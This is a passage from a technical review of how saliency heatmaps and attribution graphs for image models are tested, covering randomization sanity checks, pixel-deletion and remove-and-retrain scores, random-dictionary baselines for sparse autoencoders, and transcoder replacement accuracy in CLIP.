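| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | The map looked similar, but its signs became unrelated | Mixed |

Plain gradients, the original kind of saliency map, passed both tests, contrary to the common claim that all saliency methods failed. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Only guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, clearly failed.

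Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so large areas of two maps can match even when the bright spots move.

The mixed results have a simple cause. In an MNIST image the background is zero, so any method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value gives the background a score of zero, whatever the network has learned. Take four pixels with values $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and suppose that randomizing the weights changes their gradients from $(0.3, -0.5, 0.8, -0.6)$ to $(-0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$. The two maps are

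$$(0,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Their ordinary correlation is about −0.10 with signs but 0.92 for absolute values, so a viewer who sees only absolute values would see the digit both times. Similarly, for integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more steps.

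Even a plain gradient can trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too, but the pattern changes at the edge of a roof, and the saliency map shows a line there.

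### Do the test images decide the outcome?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images. A good map for the trained network highlights the digit in an MNIST picture, but a random network may respond to the digit too, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps can then match even if the method does depend on the weights. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since they show one centred object that matches the label.

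The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should have different maps. For one task, they combined pictures from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the first group, so a network had to ignore the baboon. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to about 77% accuracy.

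In the researchers' examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network. For a random network, and for a pretrained one without fine-tuning, the two methods highlighted both pictures. The result was similar when the researchers added shapes to MNIST digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what the model has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on example maps, and their tasks require a network to ignore an entire object. Applying guided backpropagation to an ordinary photograph is closer to the original test, in which trained and random networks gave the same map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing such a test may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

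### Noise and leftover structure

A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a factor $b$, which compares their mean values, by a factor that compares their patterns:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = b \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

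Here $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero on average, so with variances of 0.05 and $c = 0.001$, the second factor is about 0.01. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from noise rather than sensitivity to the weights.

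Another problem is the order of randomization. Partway through the test, the model has the form

$$f(x) = g\big(\phi(x)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which are still trained, and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake, then $f$ cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the randomization, which makes the two maps more similar. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16 when they randomized everything above layer 12. The lake and some grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant.

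Channels with large activations are likely to keep a strong influence after a layer is randomized, because the random weights still multiply large numbers. In networks with skip connections, some of the signal also bypasses the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation should not have changed completely.

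These arguments weaken any ranking of methods by how quickly their maps change. They don't explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when every layer was random, since no trained $\phi$ was left. Yona and Greenfeld's account might, because even a fully random network can respond to the most conspicuous object. Several of Binder's co-authors helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on the original test, but their arguments don't depend on that method being good.

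### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. This reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of the gap, but most of it remained.

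The other version avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole model is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The original map is $e$, the map for the random model is $\hat{e}$, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the importance scores. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the range. If the entropy is 2.0 for the original map and 2.5 for the random model's map, $q$ is 0.25. The idea is that a random model's output contains less information, so its map should look more random.

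This change reordered the methods considerably, and guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, which included only convolutional networks. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights but score poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, maps of random numbers ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

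The entropy score has a weakness too, because a histogram ignores position. If the bright area moved from the dog to the grass and the mix of bright and dark pixels stayed the same, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, with 1 as a perfect score. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the entropy version did modestly better, scoring between 0.55 and 0.74.

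### Heatmaps for vision transformers

There is less evidence for transformers. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomized ten randomly chosen layers in each of two pretrained vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. Using pictures of cats and dogs, they measured how much the explanation maps changed as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. The maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all generally changed a lot. For plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the change was greater in the smaller model, perhaps because ten layers are a larger share of it.

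These results need some caution because uncorrelated noise gets a nearly perfect score on this measure, as it does with SSIM. Cedro and Chlebus also apply Grad-CAM to a normalization step in the last block. If that step comes after attention and the model uses only the class token, the patch gradients are zero, so it is unclear what the map represents.

Two less common transformer heatmaps also changed under randomization. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), the maps visibly broke up when the attention layers of DeiT-small, a compact vision transformer, were randomized from the top down. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar change, measured with correlations, for a transformer built to be easier to interpret.

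Published randomization results for attention rollout are hard to find. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) included rollout in a benchmark of 13 heatmap methods, but randomization was not one of its five criteria. In that benchmark, rollout maps were consistently stable when the image changed slightly. Stability is usually desirable, but a map that depended on very little would also be stable.

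Rollout's formula uses only the attention matrices, so randomizing the final layer, which turns the class token into logits, cannot change the map. Randomizing the last block's MLP or value vectors cannot change it either. A top-down randomization test would therefore begin by destroying the model's predictions while leaving the rollout map identical.

Randomizing the whole transformer should have a much larger effect. Small random weights make attention nearly uniform. With exactly uniform attention over $N$ tokens and $L$ layers, every patch gets the same score:

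$$\text{score of each patch} = \frac{1 - 0.5^L}{N}$$

For 12 layers and 197 tokens, this is about 0.005, so the heatmap is flat. If the trained model's map is not flat, rollout would pass this version of the test. This would show only that rollout depends on learned attention, not that it depends on how the model tells a cat from a dog.

### Do trained features beat random ones?

For an attribution graph, there are two things to randomize: the model and the dictionary, meaning the set of features that an autoencoder or transcoder has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomized parts of the dictionary. They tested two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and trained three kinds of restricted autoencoder:

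- In one, the decoder directions were random and fixed, so training could only adjust when each feature was active.
- In another, the decoder directions could move a little, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the last, the encoder directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and what each feature wrote.

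Normal autoencoders beat these baselines only narrowly, though they should win easily if the standard evaluations reward meaningful features. To test interpretability, one language model described what activates a feature, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. The baselines scored 0.87 and the normal autoencoders 0.90. On sparse probing, which checks whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Guessing would score 0.5 on either measure.

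Causal editing gave 0.73 against 0.72. This test transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

These headline figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the results for one type of autoencoder in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

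| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across all the models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the evaluations are weak than that training achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders.

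"Near random" also leaves more freedom than it may seem to. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a learned direction at right angles to $r$. A feature could therefore lean quite strongly towards something meaningful. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. Learned tilting is unlikely to explain most of the result.

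Another objection is that features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. With five features per concept, the trained autoencoder in the table scored 0.85 on sparse probing and the best baseline scored 0.80. Training helps a little more here, but an attribution graph usually gives each feature its own node and name, so its explanation depends on single features being meaningful.

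Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the top-k type, which several vision studies use, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. If the same happens with images, a graph could reconstruct most of the activations well and still lack a node for a rare but decisive visual property.

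### Random baselines in vision

There is less evidence from vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They did not test transcoders, which most attribution graphs use, and they say the gaps between trained and random versions may not be the same size for transcoders.

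In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and a supervised vision transformer. To score a feature, they captioned 16 parts of each image, had a language model infer the feature's meaning from the captions, and correlated its predictions with the feature's real activations. The mean scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance.

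Different measures of interpretability also ranked the autoencoders differently. The autoencoder with the best caption score, 0.43, scored only 0.001 on a measure of how closely a feature's top images resemble one another. The autoencoder with the best image resemblance score, 0.106, had a caption score of 0.16. The result of a comparison between trained and random features could therefore depend on the chosen measure.

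As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, and the mean score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01. This confirms that the score depends on the captions matching the image parts, but the control does not show how well features from a random dictionary would score. In a small user study, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

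Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, did the opposite experiment. They trained normal sparse autoencoders on randomly initialized transformers and still found features. This resembles Yona and Greenfeld's point about heatmaps. A random network still gives similar activations to similar inputs, so green patches may form a recognizable group before any training. An autoencoder could then find a "green" feature that reflects the photographs rather than anything the network learned.

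### A randomization test for a whole attribution graph

These results suggest how to test a complete graph. Randomizing the vision model and rebuilding the graph with the original dictionaries would be the simplest test, but almost any graph would pass it, because the features would no longer fit the activations. The error nodes would then grow, and that alone would change the graph.

This approach has the opposite problem for some graphs. Ding and colleagues' edge weights depend only on the dictionaries, so randomizing the model would not change them. It could change the graph only through the feature activations.

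A better test would be to train new dictionaries on the randomized model, with the same images, dictionary size and sparsity, and then build graphs for the same photographs and class logit in both models.

The new dictionaries make the graphs hard to compare, because feature 512 in one has no connection with feature 512 in the other. Researchers could match features by how similarly they respond to a separate set of images, and compare the edges between matched pairs. They should also compare the labels that people assign without knowing which model a graph describes, and the share of influence that comes from error nodes.

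Autoencoders are sensitive to their random starting values, so two graphs of the same trained model will differ as well. Without a correction for this, an unstable method would pass easily, just as noisy heatmaps do. If $D$ measures the difference between two graphs, $G_1$ and $G_2$ come from separate dictionaries for the trained model, and $G_R$ comes from the random model, a useful score is

$$R = \frac{D(G_1, G_R)}{D(G_1, G_2)}$$

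If the two trained graphs differ by 0.2 and the random one differs from them by 0.6, $R$ is 3. A value near 1 would mean that learning affected the graph no more than the dictionary's starting values did.

A label test would be more demanding because both models would be trained, one on correct labels and the other on shuffled ones. Each would have its own dictionaries. Features for colours and image edges might be similar in both models, so most of the difference should appear in the later layers and in the graph edges to the logit. For CLIP, researchers could shuffle the captions instead. DINOv2 learns without labels or captions, so only the weight test applies to it directly.

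Finally, researchers could build graphs for the trained model from Korznikov-style dictionaries with partly random features. If people found these graphs as convincing as graphs from fully learned dictionaries, and the graphs predicted the effects of ablation equally well, the learned features would add little to the explanation. Comparing a circuit with randomly chosen nodes is a different control, because it does not test the dictionary.

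The weight test would be practical for at least one existing design. At the training speed reported for the residual replacement model, training three sets of autoencoders for a trained model and three for a randomized one would take about 70 to 85 hours on one consumer graphics card, plus time for people to label the features.

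## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction?

Randomization tests check whether a heatmap depends on the model, but a heatmap can pass them and still mark the wrong pixels. A more direct test is to remove the pixels it marks as important and run the model again. This test suits heatmaps, but the nodes of an attribution graph are features, so researchers remove those inside the model instead.

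### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two scores. For the deletion score, they blank out pixels from most to least important and record the probability of the predicted class as they go. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower score is better because it means the probability fell early.

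Suppose two heatmaps for the same photograph give these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5375 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area for map A:

$$0.25 \times \left( \frac{0.9 + 0}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 \right) = 0.3125$$

Map A is better by this measure. Removing its top quarter of pixels lowers the model's predicted probability by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for map B.

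The insertion score instead measures how quickly the probability rises as pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the image, most important first. A higher score is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that did not depend on human opinions about what matters. If a model recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, a heatmap that correctly marks the road would score worse when compared with a box drawn around the car.

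They also found that the choice of fill matters. Pixels added to a plain canvas can create evidence that was never in the photograph, such as an oval patch that may look like a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it leaves no sharp edges around the restored area. For deletion, they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained.

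Deletion and insertion scores can favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested coarser and finer grids in one heatmap method for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. Finer grids improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper treats deletion as the better score because its early steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an image that looks nothing like it.

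### Damaged images and retraining

The main objection to both scores is that the probability may fall only because the damaged image looks strange to the model.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, although the original network could not use it.

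ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the heatmaps highlighted more informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show the advantage of retraining the model after removing inputs. Only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the answer, and they ranked the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

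On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages maps from noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. These results cover ResNet-50 on three datasets and do not include Grad-CAM or attention rollout.

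ROAR requires a lot of computation. Testing 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five networks trained for each combination, took 1,350 training runs.

Retraining also tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network recognizes dogs by their snouts. With the snouts removed, a new network can learn to use the ears, so accuracy stays high and a faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs cause this problem. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal because it should drop suddenly once the last redundant input is gone.

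### The shape of the hole

A heatmap can also get a good ROAR score without containing any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two-pixel images whose label depends only on the first pixel. Some models might use the first pixel and others mistakenly use the second, and a faithful map marks whichever one the model uses. When that is the second pixel, ROAR removes it, and the retrained network can still read the label from the first.

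ROAR rewards a map for marking pixels that are informative in the data, even if the model doesn't use them. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets the better score because removing that pixel reduces the retrained network's accuracy to chance every time.

In real photographs, the shape of the removed area has a similar effect. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from bird photographs without using a model to choose them. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered holes leave parts of every region visible, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

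ROAR gives smooth heatmaps an advantage. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map itself, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. The effect on Grad-CAM was inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth.

Grad-CAM may have benefited from this bias in other studies. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better and slightly outperformed the study's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

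Removing pixels can also make a good heatmap look bad. If a map outlines a heron precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a grey, heron-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognize. Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 and proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours and a little noise. This makes the hole harder to detect and reduces the need for retraining.

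Smooth maps still have an advantage under ROAD, however. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. They recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score.

### Dropping tokens

Vision transformers allow another solution because they process a list of tokens and can run on a shorter list. Researchers can block attention to a patch's token so that the other tokens receive no information from it. This is called attention masking, and it avoids having to choose a fill colour for the patch.

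Removing patch tokens from a vision transformer may still give it an unfamiliar kind of input if it saw only complete images in training, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the shape of the removed region. The method does not work for convolutional networks, so it cannot be used to compare their heatmaps with those of transformers.

In a September 2026 study of breast MRI scans, Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three kinds of fill. Their "black" and "white" fills were ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of the test scans. The third was the darkest value in each scan. The table gives deletion scores for a random ranking and three class-specific heatmaps. Gradient attention rollout uses gradients to focus rollout on one class.

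| Heatmap | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by only 0.008 with the black fill, but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random with the black fill and clearly better with attention masking. The black patches probably disrupted the model so much that their location hardly mattered.

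Poolpol and colleagues conclude that attention masking is more reliable, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. That is plausible, but a wider gap between methods doesn't prove that the test is more accurate. Their finding that the best method depends on the fill also calls for some caution, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swapped first place but were never more than 0.01 apart, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

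The ranking also depended on how much of the curve the researchers counted. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM tied over the whole curve, but over the first 30% of removals, rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117. The early part may matter more in practice, since people mostly look at the brightest areas of a heatmap.

These results all come from one model, which classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly. A heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, but the ranking of methods could differ for a better one.

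### Attention rollout against Grad-CAM

A May 2026 study, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared several heatmaps on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The model sorts semiconductor wafers into nine classes according to where on the wafer the faulty chips are. The researchers removed pixels by setting them to zero, which represents the background in these images. These are the deletion scores for 198 test images:

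| Heatmap | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 |
| Random ranking | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Attention rollout did much better than a random ranking, but Grad-CAM did not. Following attention back through all the layers seems to have helped, since full rollout averaged 0.211 across three training runs, compared with 0.367 for the last layer's attention alone (lower is better).

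The Grad-CAM result may be less meaningful than it looks. The study computed Grad-CAM at the last transformer layer, and its example map for ViT-Tiny is blank. The map would be blank if the calculation used the patch tokens that leave this layer, because their gradients are zero. A blank map cannot rank pixels, so it should score close to random. Grad-CAM also did about as badly as random on two convolutional networks in the study, where it often marked nearly the same corner of every wafer.

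Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the heatmap method RISE along with their scores. RISE covers random parts of the image, runs the model on each masked version and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. Its good score is partly to be expected, since both RISE and the deletion test black out pixels. RISE also needed 4,000 forward passes per image, compared with one for rollout.

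Rollout's advantage disappeared when the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. Its score rose to 0.693, while Grad-CAM on a modified ResNet-18 had the best score with this fill, 0.559. The study suggests that the model can still recognize a small cluster of faulty chips after blurring. If so, a map can score worse because it marks exactly the right spot. The study gives no random baseline for this fill, so it is unclear whether rollout was still informative.

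Rollout also did poorly on a second dataset of photographs of manufactured products. On a pretrained ViT-Tiny, it scored 0.770 and RISE scored 0.656. Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on the ResNet-18. Yet rollout's maps overlapped the products' real defects more than those of any other method in the comparison.

The study suggests that pretraining may explain the difference between the datasets. Alternatively, the test itself may have worked badly. The model only classified products as defective or not, and all 200 test images showed defects. A blacked-out area may look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high even with the real defect removed.

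The breast MRI study found the opposite of the wafer study. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and rollout 0.413 (lower is better), and both beat the random ranking. When Poolpol and colleagues removed Grad-CAM's class information by averaging its maps across classes, its score rose to 0.475 and it lost its lead over rollout. The same averaging barely changed HiResCAM's score, from 0.417 to 0.421, so averaging may also damage Grad-CAM's maps in some other way.

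The two studies used different models, images and ways of removing pixels, and possibly different versions of Grad-CAM, so they do not establish whether rollout or Grad-CAM is better in general. Anyone choosing between the two methods would need to test both on the model in question, using more than one kind of fill for the removed pixels and comparing the results with those from removing pixels in random order.

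### Adding features to a heatmap

The closest thing to a test of a hybrid is a TU Wien master's thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026). It uses sparse autoencoder features to adjust TransMM, a heatmap method that combines attention with gradients.

The method gives each patch $t$ a score at a few chosen layers. It multiplies the activation $z_{t,k}$ of each feature by the effect of that feature on the logit, then adds up the results:

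$$s_t = \sum_k z_{t,k}\,(d_k \cdot g_t)$$

Here $d_k$ is the feature's decoder vector and $g_t$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the patch's activation vector. If a patch has a "fur" feature with an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.5, and a "grass" feature with an activation of 1 and an effect of −0.3, its score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7.

The method then compares each score with the median for the image, which gives a standardized score $\hat{s}_t$, and converts this into a multiplier for the attention that the patch receives:

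$$w_t = c^{\,\tanh(\kappa \hat{s}_t)}$$

For ImageNet, Šula set $c$ to 10 and $\kappa$ to 0.5. A typical score leaves a patch's attention unchanged. A standardized score of 2 multiplies it by about 5.8, and a score of −2 multiplies it by about 0.17. TransMM then continues as usual.

### SaCo and pixel flipping

Šula measured faithfulness in three ways, all of which replaced patches with the image's average value without retraining the model. Pixel flipping is essentially the deletion score applied to patches, though the thesis reports it on a different scale. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of 20 patches and measures whether sets with higher total importance cause larger drops in the logit.

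The deletion curve reveals little about the least important patches because it removes them only after all the others. SaCo addresses this by dividing the patches into groups by importance and removing each group separately from the intact image. It then checks, for every pair of groups, whether removing the more important group caused the larger drop. Each pair raises the SaCo score if the order is right and lowers it if the order is wrong, in proportion to the difference in importance between the two groups.

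For example, suppose three groups have importances of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ahead of the other two, which contributes 3 and 5. The other two are in the wrong order, which contributes −2. The score is the sum divided by the largest possible sum:

$$\mathrm{SaCo} = \frac{3 + 5 - 2}{3 + 5 + 2} = 0.6$$

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1.

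The thesis compares plain TransMM with the adjusted version and with a control that shuffles the decoder vectors, so that each feature's activation is paired with another feature's direction. The ImageNet results are for a CLIP model on 10,000 images, and the medical results are for vision transformers trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Heatmap | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
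|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Plain TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | With features | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled features | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |
| Chest X-rays | Plain TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With features | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | With shuffled features | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | Plain TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With features | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
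| | With shuffled features | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |

The features improved all nine results, but by very different amounts. On ImageNet, SaCo rose by 35% while pixel flipping improved by only 3.5%. Šula suggests that TransMM already finds the most important patches, which have the most effect on the pixel flipping score, and that the features mainly correct the order of the less important patches. The thesis leaves testing this explanation to future work.

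The method also had some advantage in the comparison because Šula chose its layers and settings using the same three metrics, on separate validation images, while plain TransMM had nothing to tune.

### Do the features make the difference?

Šula takes the shuffled control as strong evidence that the features' meaning matters. The control does show that an arbitrary sparse adjustment would not work equally well, but on the endoscopy images shuffled features still produced about 40% of the gain in SaCo.

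But the formula for the patch score points to a simpler explanation. Since the score adds up all the features, it can be rearranged:

$$s_t = \Big( \sum_k z_{t,k}\, d_k \Big) \cdot g_t = (\hat{x}_t - b) \cdot g_t$$

The sum in brackets is the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ of the activation vector, minus its constant offset $b$. The score depends on the individual features only through this sum, so it is close to input times gradient, applied to the patch's activation vector inside the model. The autoencoders for ImageNet explained about 99% of the variance in most layers, so we should be able to compute almost the same score without them.

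Shuffling the decoder vectors damages the reconstruction, which would make the heatmap worse even if no feature had a clear meaning. A better control, which the thesis does not include, would calculate the multiplier directly from the original activation vector minus the offset. If that worked equally well, the improvement would come from using gradients at more places in the model, not from the features.

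The features do show why a patch became brighter or dimmer. In photographs of academic gowns, a feature that responds to faces reduced the importance of the wearer's face. In photographs of vultures, a feature for feathers and animal skin reduced the importance of the bird itself, and the heatmap became less faithful. An ordinary heatmap would show the same changes but not what caused them.

The final explanation is still a heatmap, with one importance score per patch and no edges between features. The tests also remove patches from the image, not features from the model. A better SaCo score is therefore not evidence that an attribution graph built from the same features would be faithful.

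## Does the graph match the original model when its features are removed?

A heatmap only ranks patches, and erasing patches tests that ranking. An attribution graph contains more detailed claims, for example that the feature "round" contributes to the feature "apple", which contributes to the logit. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to test these claims. If the graph is right, removing "round" should weaken "apple" and lower the logit, while removing a feature that the graph leaves out should change little.

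Many attribution graphs describe a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the original model's MLPs. A simpler check to run before removing features is whether the replacement model gives the same outputs as the original, as it should at least do.

### Replacement accuracy

Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced MLPs in CLIP with cross-layer transcoders and measured how often the model still chose the right class name for an image. They did not correct the transcoders' errors, so an error in one layer affected all later layers. The table shows accuracy in percent after they replaced all 12 MLPs in CLIP ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each token had 128 active features.

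| Dataset | Original model | Class token replaced | Patch tokens replaced | All tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 38.94 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.74 | 68.90 |

Replacing the MLPs for the class token alone did not hurt performance, but this is an easy test because the patch tokens still went through the original MLPs and the class token collected the results through attention. Most of the visual processing therefore took place in the original network. A graph that traces "apple" back to "green" and "round" depends on the transcoders for the patches, so the drop from 80.42% to 68.90% on ImageNet-100 is more relevant.

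Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out. On CIFAR-100, replacing the class token's MLPs changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the model gave a different answer for 10.4% of the images. Replacing the patch tokens' MLPs instead changed 35.2% of the answers.

Most of the damage came from the early layers. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 80.44% when all tokens were replaced from layer 7 onwards, compared with 75.36% from layer 3 onwards. Replacing only the later layers is easier partly because errors have fewer layers to build up over. In the last layer, the MLP outputs for the patches can't affect the answer, since no attention layer follows to carry them to the class token.

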